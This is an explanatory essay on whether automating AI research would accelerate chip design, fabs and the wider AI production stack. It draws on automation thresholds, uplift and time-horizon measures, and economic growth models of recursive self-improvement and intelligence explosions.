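# Would automating AI research speed up the whole AI production stack, and how could automation thresholds be tested?

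## The stages of making AI, and what it means to automate one

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. The work covers algorithms, training methods, experiments and the engineering behind them. People did nearly all of it until a few years ago, but AI models now do a growing share.

An AI system needs more than better software, though. A model runs on chips, which are made in factories full of specialised machines and housed in data centres that use a great deal of power. It also needs data to learn from and someone to put it to use. The AI production stack consists of the physical and organisational parts of this list. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR (a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI systems can do), treats AI research and AI production as two separate domains in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, and expects them to set the pace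 for every other sector. Research could speed up while production stays about as slow as it is now, or faster research could speed up production too. Which happens depends largely on who does the work at each stage and whether that work is mental or physical.

### The stages in order

Thousands of researchers and engineers at AI companies do software research. Their experiments use a lot of computing power, but the work requires no physical labor.

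Chip design and process engineering are mostly mental work too. Engineers at Nvidia and Google lay out the circuits of their companies' AI chips. Process engineers at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, work out how to print those circuits reliably, and researchers at the Dutch firm ASML improve the machines that do the printing. Unlike software researchers, these people have to run many of their experiments on real materials.

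Chip factories, or fabs, and their suppliers depend on physical work. Miners dig out high-purity quartz, other firms turn it into silicon wafers, and fab technicians maintain the machines that etch the wafers into chips. When Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discussed fab work in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Lee guessed that machines already handle most of the routine tasks, though he claims no special knowledge of the industry. People are still needed because machines break, and because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that no textbook contains, such as which settings keep a particular machine working.

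Construction crews, electricians and plant operators build and run data centres and power stations, so this stage is largely physical. People write, label and grade the examples that models learn from, and models now generate some of these examples. Producing this data is mental work, except where the data has to come from a laboratory or a robot. Engineers and managers at the firms that use AI handle deployment, the last stage. Most of this work is fitting a model into existing work processes and deciding how far to trust its output.

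The stack has no clear boundary. Clara Collier, who led the conversation between Cotra and Lee, pointed out that somebody also has to mine the ores and run the logistics, and that the chips and energy behind AI are hard to separate from the rest of the economy. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people.

### Three loops

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill describe three feedback loops in this chain through which AI could begin to speed up its own improvement.

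In the software loop, AI develops better algorithms, training methods and synthetic data, which improve the AI that develops the next round of software. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work at firms like Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. The same number of factories then produces better chips, and the AI trained and run on them can do better chip research. In the chip production loop, the only one that needs robots, AI and robots make more chips by mining the materials and building and operating the fabs.

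All three loops raise effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose a company doubles its stock of chips and finds a training method that needs half the computation for the same result. Its effective compute quadruples, with one doubling from the chips and one from software.

Each loop has a built-in delay. Training a new leading model took about three months when the essay came out, and improvements made after training can take much less. Engineers have to fit a new chip technology into the factories, which then have to print a stock of new chips, and this takes many months. Building a fab takes years. If one took three years, a software team could train twelve successive generations of models before it opened.

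These averages cover very different kinds of work. A factory can often start printing a new Nvidia design immediately, whereas an improved ASML machine must first be built and installed in a fab. Forethought argues that a loop need not move at the pace of its slowest part, because AI will take over the quick parts first and the resulting progress will shorten the slow ones. That may be right, but the argument rests on part of what is in dispute, namely that gains in software reach the factory.

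The paper predicts that the stages will be automated in order of their delays, starting with software, which has the shortest. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can produce the training data themselves and observe their own staff at work. They also have the strongest motive to start there because they see results soonest. Chip research is harder to automate because its tasks are more varied and much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at firms that are not AI companies. Checking automatically whether hardware research has succeeded is also difficult. Chip production comes last because it involves mental and physical tasks across the whole supply chain, and robotics has been a slow part of AI. Even if AI mastered software and chip research at the same time, software would advance faster because its feedback loop is shorter.

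A loop may or may not keep accelerating once AI runs it. The authors' rough odds that it will are lowest for software and highest for chip production. They call fast acceleration an intelligence explosion and distinguish three types. The first needs only software, the second also needs better chip technology, and the third needs the full stack. The loops do not match the list of stages exactly. Data generation counts as software, while mining and construction belong to chip production. Deployment has no loop of its own, although revenue from customers pays for a good part of the next round of chips.

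### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

A claim that AI has automated a stage requires a threshold. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three, each by what would happen if either the humans or the AIs in the workforce vanished.

Adequacy is the first point at which a sector would still produce something with all humans removed. Output might fall catastrophically, but not to zero. Cotra holds that no major sector of the economy has ever reached this point. Parity is the first point at which removing the AIs would slow a sector more than removing the humans, though people may still be better at many important tasks. Supremacy is the first point at which removing the humans would raise a sector's output. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a human working with a chess program can avoid weakening its play only by deferring to it on every move.

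Cotra applies the three thresholds to both AI research and AI production, and gives dates for the resulting six milestones. She expects the research milestones to come first. In her account, AI systems that reach supremacy in research would learn new skills from far less data than today's models need, including the skills of operating robots and making semiconductors. Passing the production thresholds would then mainly require deploying AI widely enough and manufacturing enough machines for it to operate. Lee disputes the "mainly", pointing out that sidewalk delivery robots seemed to work well when he wrote about them six years earlier but are still not everywhere.

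The losses from removing humans and from removing machines need not add up to 100%. If removing the humans would cut output by 70%, removing the machines could still cut it by more than 30%. In Cotra's example of a farm, removing the farmers cuts output by 100%, because the tractors stand idle. Removing the tractors and all other machinery would leave the farmers with medieval methods, which she thinks would cut yields by well over 90%. The two losses add up to more than 190% because most of the harvest depends on both farmers and machines, so it is counted twice.

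Let Y be the output of AIs and humans together, A the output of AIs alone, and H the output of humans alone. Removing the humans reduces output by a fraction 1 − A/Y, and removing the AIs reduces it by 1 − H/Y. These losses add up to 2 − (A + H)/Y, which equals 1, or 100%, only when A + H = Y, meaning that neither group affects the other's productivity. The sum is higher when the groups help each other and lower when either could do most of the job alone.

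Suppose AI research produces 100 units of progress a year with humans and AIs together, 20 without the humans, and 45 without the AIs. It has passed adequacy, because it still makes some progress without the humans. It has not reached parity, because losing the humans would reduce progress by 80 units, while losing the AIs would reduce it by only 55. If it instead produced 50 units without the humans and 30 without the AIs, it would have passed parity, because losing the AIs would reduce progress by more than losing the humans (70 units against 50). This is true even though losing the humans would still halve its output. It would have passed supremacy if it produced 105 units without the humans, more than the 100 it produces with both.

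Cotra used a single cut-off before she settled on these terms. In a Planned Obsolescence post with her predictions for 2026, she counted AI research as (nearly) fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and see its progress on relevant benchmarks slow by less than 25%. She imagined researchers setting broad goals, each requiring several person-years of work, and teams of thousands of AI agents doing the rest. In the invented example, more than 75 units must remain without the humans to meet this cut-off, so the case with 50 fails.

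Cotra calls the 25% figure arbitrary and places it somewhat beyond parity, but the definitions don't guarantee that parity comes first. If AIs alone could produce 80 units and humans alone 90, AI research would satisfy the 25% rule while still short of parity. This case would be odd, since each workforce would be close to redundant, but it is a reason to keep the two tests separate.

Adequacy in production is also a lower bar than self-sufficiency. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) describes a population of AI systems that could maintain and multiply itself, along with its machines and factories, if every human died. A stack that made a few chips a year without people would be adequate, but it would not be self-sufficient if chips wore out faster than it replaced them, because the AI population would shrink.

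### What AI could do and what it does

A task can be automatable without being automated, because people may keep doing it themselves. In the same Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra imagines AI systems that could build and maintain power plants by operating robots, while people still do the job. If all humans then died, the AIs might be unable to build the robots they needed in time to keep the grid running.

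Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical limits would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist, since AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can. The delay looks longer in other industries. When a new Anthropic model reached the top of METR's measuring range in May 2026, the Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that this result would not by itself persuade firms to hand work over. A researcher at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, predicted when AI would be able to do several of the researcher's own tasks, but added that this was not a forecast of losing the job by then.

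The share of tasks that AI performs is a poor guide to the thresholds, at least in physical work. Lee expects cheap specialised robots to take over 95% to 99% of many physical jobs, with people hired to do the rest, such as carrying parts to the robots or repairing them. A factory like this would be almost fully automated by a count of tasks, but it may not even be adequate by Cotra's definition, because it would produce nothing if nobody brought the parts.

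### Measures of progress in software

Uplift is how many times more productive people are with AI than without it. A person's uplift is easily confused with a company's. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal work in 2026. Staff who used the most capable internal model put their own uplift at about 12 on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Over the past year, the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before. METR treated the staff's answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain is not the company's, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. An engineer who writes code twelve times faster may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,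 as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model can run unattended. The model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of that length. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed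 at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

The tasks are well-defined pieces of software work, and METR compares the models with people who are new to the project. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizons greatly overstate the length of real research task that AI can finish. Horizons are also shorter outside software. METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, and about two minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in real-world coffee-making. The longest software horizon at about that time was nearly five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Coffee-making is a single task, but the difference is in the direction Forethought's ordering would suggest.

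The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single capability score that Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a statistical model that estimates each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so two models can share a scale even if an old benchmark has become too easy for one of them. The units are arbitrary, and *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 (medium setting) at 150. The 1.9 figure for Anthropic is a change in the growth rate of the company's own version of this index.

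### From one stage to the next

Index points and time horizons can show that AI research is speeding up, but they don't measure whether that gain speeds up other stages, such as chip manufacturing. Cotra and Lee discussed a small example of this problem when they considered replacing the people in a TSMC fab. Lee asked whether the fab would run dramatically faster without them. If the people are not the bottleneck (an input that limits output however much the other inputs grow), replacing them would save the owner some salaries but add few chips to the world's supply. Cotra answered that the gain would come mainly from building more fabs, because TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects.

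Partial automation would not settle this disagreement, because designing chips faster doesn't necessarily produce more of them, and a factory that uses robots may still need people. Cotra would like someone to map the whole stack, record what humans and robots do at each step, and track how many people the stack needs over time. Even in AI research, where the measurements are best, she doubts that anyone could easily tell when AIs reach adequacy, since no company would bother to hand its research over to AIs that could only just manage it.

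## Growth models of software research: when faster research keeps speeding up

AI research could double its pace and stay there, or each gain could bring a larger one, so that the pace keeps climbing. Economists use growth models to work out which to expect. The simplest models hold computing power fixed and cover only the loop in which better AI software speeds up software research.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, build such a model one link at a time. People use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from slight feedback to full automation, so they define a narrower term, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute. Full automation does not guarantee this, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, although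 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

### From harder ideas to a feedback loop

The model starts from an equation for innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level. If training takes a third as much compute as before, A has tripled. (The compute needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.) The equation gives the speed at which A grows:

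dA/dt = L^λ × A^φ

L is the amount of research labour, and the exponents are elasticities. A 1% rise in L raises the flow of new improvements by λ percent, with λ at most 1 because extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. A 1% rise in A raises the flow by φ percent. Earlier discoveries can raise φ by making later ones easier, but people also find the easy ones first, which lowers it.

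The percentage growth rate of A is dA/dt divided by A. With a fixed number of researchers, it rises over time only if φ is greater than 1. In industries from farming to semiconductors, φ is well below 1, and progress has stayed steady only because they kept adding more researchers. Studies of AI software find the same when they exclude AI's own contribution.

Cunningham and colleagues then put that contribution in. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. A now affects its own growth directly, through φ, and also by way of capability. The strength of this second path is the product of its two links, so A accelerates without outside help when

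φ + (response of improvements to capability × response of capability to efficiency) > 1

The left side is the total elasticity. In a hypothetical example, φ is 0.5, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 2%, and a 1% gain in capability brings 0.2% more improvements. The total is 0.5 + (2 × 0.2) = 0.9, which is too low for progress to accelerate. If a 1% gain in capability instead brought 0.3% more improvements, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate.

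A small difference in elasticity, such as 0.9 versus 1.1, has a larger effect with every doubling of A. If the first doubling takes a year and the total elasticity is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before, and the tenth takes three and a half years. At exactly 1, every doubling takes a year. At 1.2, each takes about 13% less time than the last, and the tenth takes three and a half months. If the elasticity stayed at 1.2, the doubling times would add up to less than eight years, and A would grow without limit within that time, which is an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. Some limit would presumably lower the elasticity first.

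### Putting numbers on the loop

To measure the loop, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiments into a single quantity, research effort, and assume that all of it acts on algorithms in the same way. Past records of mostly human research can then stand in for research by AI. With this assumption they rearrange the condition into three factors:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

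The return to research is λ/(1 − φ), where λ now refers to total research effort. When progress has been steady, this equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, according to a 2024 estimate. Staff numbers and experimental compute at the leading companies have also about tripled each year, so the return is about ln 3/ln 3, or 1.

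The paper estimates how much capability responds to better algorithms using the ECI, Epoch AI's capability score. Elasticities compare percentage changes, but differences in ECI are measured in points, so the paper defines capability as e raised to the power of the ECI. The calibration treats better algorithms as equivalent to more compute. Across the models in Epoch AI's data, 1% more training compute goes with about 0.065 more ECI points, so the elasticity is about 6.5. Doubling compute therefore corresponds to about 4.5 more points.

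The middle factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one extra ECI point has to make research more than about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if its research had become more than about 15% more productive when staff switched models.

Nobody has measured this factor properly. The paper's rough estimate uses the 16-point ECI gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Studies at the start of this period could not show that AI made engineers faster, and at the end Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at about fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is (ln 4)/16, or about 9% per point. The product of the three factors is then about 0.6, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain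 over the same 16 points.

The fourfold uplift is probably too high, and it applies to labour, which is only one input to research. If labour made up a third of research effort, the same uplift would add only about 3% per point. But the 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and the condition depends on what the next point would add. If uplift had risen from 2 to 4 over the last four of the 16 points, the recent figure would be about 17%, enough to meet the condition. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

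The return to research is uncertain too. Estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 2.5-fold to tenfold. The low estimate covers only the basic training stage at the largest scale, and the high one covers all AI software. The table applies the paper's method to four of these estimates, holding the growth in research effort at threefold.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point | Product, using the 9% estimate |
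|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% | 0.5 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% | 0.6 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |

With the highest estimate, the loop would already sustain itself. That estimate is probably too high, because research effort has also been growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth suggests that AI matters more to research, which raises the middle factor, but it also means that more effort went into each improvement, which lowers the return.

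The 0.6 estimate suggests that the true value is probably below 1, but by an unknown margin. Two of the paper's authors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration very loose in a note for METR and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider the same condition under full automation. Once AI does all the research, a company can run more AI researchers in proportion to the efficiency of its software. If nothing else limits them, the last two factors multiply to 1, and only the return to research matters. They cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for this return in three subfields of AI. If it stayed that high and no bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. With the return of 1 in the Cunningham calibration, the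 pace of fully automated research would stay constant. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is over whether the return is closer to 1 or to the higher estimates, and both rest on little data.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold from a different model. Its reproduction number, similar to the one for an epidemic, is the ratio of the research gain from each improvement to the rate at which further improvements get harder. The speed of progress doesn't show whether this ratio is above 1. More money, chips or staff speeds up progress without changing the ratio, so research can be very fast while the ratio is below 1. The ratio can also pass 1 long before anyone notices, because amplification starts slowly.

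In Burtsev's model, an industry can also reach the threshold when no single company has. Suppose each of two firms has a ratio of 0.6 on its own, and each also gains 0.5 from the other's improvements through shared tools, publications or hiring. The ratio for the pair is then 1.1, which an estimate made inside one company would miss.

### Where the loop could weaken

The elasticities will not stay constant. How quickly they fall depends on how easily the inputs to research can replace one another, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution. Inputs are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements, meaning each needs the other, if it is below 1. Suppose research has two equally weighted inputs, researchers and experimental compute, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If the number of researchers rises tenfold and compute stays the same, research effort rises by only 82%. Even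 unlimited researchers would only double the original research effort.

Human judgement could be the scarce input. If AI agents can write code and run experiments but cannot choose which experiments are worth running, each extra agent adds less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many interdependent tasks. In the model, better AI gets more research out of each chip and also reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do, so how much human work limits research depends on how fast that share falls. Chan and colleagues point out that there are no good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate, or on how much they would hold research back.

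Automated researchers also need inference compute, the chips that run finished models. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at today's running costs, one leading developer has enough compute for the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, so the number of agents may limit progress less than how much additional agents contribute. In a METR experiment, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and found inexpensive gains at first. Their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than returns to spending on human work did. The experiment covered only one task, but it gives some support to doubts that more agents will be enough.

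More efficient inference can also strengthen the loop. AI may find ways to run models with less compute, so that the same chips can run more AI researchers, who find further efficiency gains. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second loop could push the total past 1 even if the main loop fell short. Based on the NanoGPT result, they think the second loop is currently weak.

Training compute may also limit how much research speeds up. One estimate is that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for large training runs, compared with 1.5-fold for small ones. If the best new algorithms help only in larger runs, AI could discover them but have too few chips to benefit. But researchers may have found such algorithms because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have reason to seek methods that work on small runs, as university labs already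 do.

### Can more researchers make up for missing experiments?

Experimental compute is the most disputed bottleneck, and the only one for which anyone has tried to estimate the elasticity from company records. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that whether a software loop can sustain itself depends heavily on this elasticity. If researchers and compute are substitutes, the loop can sustain itself as long as φ + λ is greater than 1, which is plausible. If they are complements, a growing number of AI researchers eventually has to wait for experiments, and the loop sustains itself only if φ alone is greater than 1. If φ were that high, a fixed number of human researchers would have been enough for an explosion, and Whitfill and Wu consider that unlikely.

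The data are 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. A company that can easily replace people with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee, so the size of the response gives an estimate of the elasticity of substitution. The estimate was 2.58, meaning that when pay rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee. This makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

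Another estimate defines an experiment as a test close to the size of the company's best models, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. These models have grown so fast that one such test became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. With this definition, the estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10. An elasticity of substitution cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that extra researchers cannot make up for missing experiments at all.

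The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, and both are weakly supported. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute for each firm and year, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. The estimates are unaffected if the true ratio was different but constant. If it changed, both could be off, and the second one badly, because the assumption implies that the number of large experiments never changed. Headcounts include sales and office staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The first result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. It fell to 0.89, about the border between substitutes and complements, when they used another method.

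Better data would help in choosing between the two versions, but the choice depends mainly on whether small experiments can predict how large models behave. If people or AIs can make these predictions from an experiment a thousandth of the size, the compute for one full-size test is enough to run a thousand small ones. Researchers already make such predictions for some quantities, such as how a model's error falls with scale. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI would be no better at this than humans. If AI learned to draw more from small experiments, a fixed stock of chips would support more research each year, and compute would limit progress less as the feedback loop continued.

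### Growth spurts

Even a loop that passes the threshold may stay above it only briefly. AI will probably improve some algorithms much more than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains where results are easy to check. An agent can find out in minutes whether a change makes a model run faster, but it needs far longer to learn whether a new architecture is better.

Suppose training requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. A tenfold improvement cuts the total from 100 units to 55, and a hundredfold improvement cuts it to 50.5. However much AI improves the second process, training never becomes more than twice as efficient. Progress speeds up at first and then stalls, unless AI also starts to improve the other process.

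A spurt can also end because an algorithm approaches a natural limit. For example, if software runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, improving it can at most double its speed. In Burtsev's model, a whole research approach has such a limit. As research nears that limit, improvements get harder, the reproduction number falls back below 1, and amplification stops until a scientific advance opens a new approach.

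The delay between generations of AI limits how fast a spurt can go. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and an improvement takes three months to yield a better AI researcher, Burtsev's formula implies that a small lead takes at least five months to double, however much research is done in the meantime.

A spurt that produced two years of progress in six months would be dramatic even if the pace then returned to normal. Outside observers would have trouble telling it from the start of a lasting acceleration.

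### A speed-up without an explosion

A loop with a strength below 1 still adds to progress. At a strength of 0.6, an improvement worth 1 leads to further improvements worth 0.6, then 0.36, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 times the original gain.

*Speed-up calculator* uses this multiplier to estimate how much full automation would speed up research when the loop cannot sustain itself. Davidson credits the point to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. The calculator also counts the gain from no longer having to hire researchers, since after automation the AI workforce grows in number and quality as compute grows. Using quick best guesses, Davidson estimates that software progress would be 3.3 times as fast as today. If software accounts for half of all AI progress and compute for the other half, the overall speed-up is 0.5 + 0.5 × 3.3, or about 2.1.

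This pace is higher but steady, and it relies on compute continuing to grow at a constant rate. With a fixed stock of chips and a loop below 1, automation would still give research an initial jump in speed, but research would then slow as ideas became harder to find. The model in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* holds experimental compute fixed and gives the initial jump its own parameter, so the jump can be large even if no acceleration follows.

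In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland argue that the jump would be large. They compare today's AI companies with an imaginary one that has the same total compute but fewer researchers and less time. They argue that anyone who expects the slow company to make much less progress should also expect a company with a huge automated workforce to make much more.

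The thought experiment is a useful way to test one's intuitions, but losing researchers can slow research by a larger factor than gaining them speeds it up. In the earlier example with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a tenfold cut in researchers reduces research effort to 18% of its original level, while a tenfold increase raises it to 182%. So the slow company could be nearly paralysed and the fast one only moderately ahead. The thought experiment shows that labour matters now, but it doesn't show how much another million researchers would add.

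Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks friction would offset most of the gain. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that AI has become central to building AI and expects rapid progress in the short run, but not a fast takeoff. He argues that agents do well when they have a single number to improve, such as a model's test error, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. Much of the difficulty in finishing a model is gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without damaging its other skills. He is also cautious because people were very excited during his PhD about software that would design AI models automatically, and it never changed his job.

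Lambert also doubts that companies can use so many agents. A researcher who directs three or four of them gains a lot, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day, and he expects AI managers to have the same problem. Agents built from the same model also tend to try the same solutions. He cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a tenth of a job cannot be divided among workers, even unlimited workers finish it at most ten times faster. Leaders will also still argue over who gets the chips, since no company is likely to hand billions of dollars of compute to agents without people deciding which ideas to pursue.

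In the growth model, these frictions make research effort respond less to capability. They are good reasons to expect a loop below 1, though Lambert does not measure any of them, and agents that learned to plan research would weaken the first two. They count less against Davidson's estimate, which already assumes a loop that weakens each time round. His 3.3 is also well below a ceiling of ten from Amdahl's law.

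Lambert predicts that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. What a linear trend would imply depends on the scale. Each doubling of effective compute adds about the same number of points on the ECI, so a straight line there means that effective compute is growing by a constant percentage. With a fixed stock of chips, that would require the research feedback loop to be right at the threshold between speeding up and slowing down. A straight line in algorithmic efficiency would mean that research was slowing down, with each doubling taking twice as long as the last.

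## Growth models of the full stack: how software gains reach chips, data and output

A software loop too weak to keep accelerating by itself could still do so with help from the rest of the stack. Better AI may design better chips, which run more AI researchers. Better AI also earns money, which buys more chips and data. Economists have begun to add these routes to their growth models, which show how strong the links between stages would have to be to sustain acceleration. The actual strength of those links is still mostly an open question.

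### Research sectors that feed each other

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model the economy as a network of research sectors. Ideas get harder to find in each sector, as in Jones's equation for software. But research and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. If these two feedbacks together outweigh the diminishing returns, growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising.

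When software is modeled alone, progress accelerates if a single elasticity is above 1. A network of sectors has an elasticity for each sector's effect on itself and on every other sector. These elasticities form a matrix, and progress accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1.

An invented example with two sectors shows what an eigenvalue measures. Suppose 1% better software raises the flow of software improvements by 0.8%, and 1% better hardware raises the flow of hardware improvements by 0.7%. The same hardware gain also raises the flow of software improvements by 0.3%, but better software does nothing for hardware. The largest eigenvalue is then 0.8. Hardware progress slows because 0.7 is below 1, and its boost to software fades as it slows. Software improves more than it would have alone, and may speed up for a time, but in the long run it slows too, because 0.8 is below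 1.

If 1% better software also raises the flow of hardware improvements by 0.4%, then a 1% improvement in both sectors raises the flow of software improvements by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1% and the flow of hardware improvements by 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1%. This shared value, 1.1, is the largest eigenvalue. Both flows now grow faster than the levels they build on, so progress accelerates, though it would not in either sector alone. If software and hardware each take a year to double at first, every doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, and the tenth takes about six and a half months. For hardware on its own, the tenth doubling would take six and a half years.

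| Effect of 1% better software on the flow of hardware improvements | Largest eigenvalue | Progress in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | Slows |
| 0.1% | 0.93 | Slows |
| 0.2% | 1.00 | Grows at a constant rate |
| 0.3% | 1.05 | Accelerates |
| 0.4% | 1.10 | Accelerates |

When two sectors' effects on themselves are each below 1, the tipping point depends on how far each falls short. Progress accelerates if the product of the two cross-links is larger than the product of the shortfalls. Software falls short by 0.2 and hardware by 0.3, so the product of the cross-links has to exceed 0.06. With a link of 0.3 from hardware to software, the link back has to exceed 0.2. A link in only one direction is never enough, however strong, because the product is then zero. The rule also means that a little automation outside software can matter a lot. If software's effect on itself were 0.9 instead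 of 0.8, the link to hardware would only have to exceed 0.1.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, in which AI does all software research but automates only 5% of the other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, where growth goes to infinity, within six years.

Some limit outside the model would stop growth before that point. The six-year figure also assumes that software research is already fully automated, so it is not a forecast. This is one reason the result is compatible with the rough figure of 0.6 that Cunningham and colleagues give for the present software loop. Their figure describes AI that helps human researchers, while the simulation starts after AI has replaced them and lets other sectors contribute.

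Davidson and his coauthors also find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. By Amdahl's law, output can rise at most tenfold while people still do a tenth of the work. If the human share then halves every year, the ceiling rises to 20, 40 and 80 times the original output, which allows steady growth but not growth that keeps accelerating. For that, each halving would have to take less time than the last. The last tasks to be automated are presumably the hardest, so the halvings might well take longer instead.

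### Revenue that buys chips

A company can get around some of this by buying more chips, without automating a chip factory. In an ordinary economy, diminishing returns to capital keep growth on a steady path. AI changes this by letting capital replace labour, and growth becomes explosive when each dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output, as World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains.

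In Cunningham and colleagues' model, progress accelerates if three terms, one for each feedback loop, add up to more than 1. The first term is the software loop. In the second loop, more capable AI raises output, which pays for training compute and data, which make AI more capable. In the third, output pays for the compute used in research, both for experiments and for running AI researchers. The model assumes that 1% more output raises purchases of compute and data by 1% each.

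"Output" can mean either GDP or one AI company's revenue, and the two meanings lead to very different conclusions. If the software loop has a strength of 0.6, the other terms must contribute the remaining 0.4. In the paper's calibration, 1% more training compute adds 0.065 points on the ECI, so if training compute had to supply all of that 0.4, each extra ECI point would have to raise output by about 6% (0.4 divided by 6.5).

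No effect of AI on GDP measured so far is nearly that large. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, during which the best models will presumably gain many ECI points.

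A single company could plausibly meet the 6% threshold. Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year. If a company tripled its revenue while its best model gained 16 ECI points, as in the uplift estimate, its revenue would have risen by about 7% per point. That would be just enough if better models caused all of the growth, but some of it surely came from customers who were slow to discover what older models could already do. Cunningham and colleagues leave estimating this version of the condition to future work, so the calculation shows only that the revenue loop is too large to omit.

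The loop is also weaker for the industry than for one firm. A single company can buy more chips without much effect on their price. If all companies bid for the output of the same fabs, some of the extra money goes to higher prices, and the number of chips rises only as fast as people can build factories and power plants. Revenue encourages this construction but doesn't shorten the time it takes.

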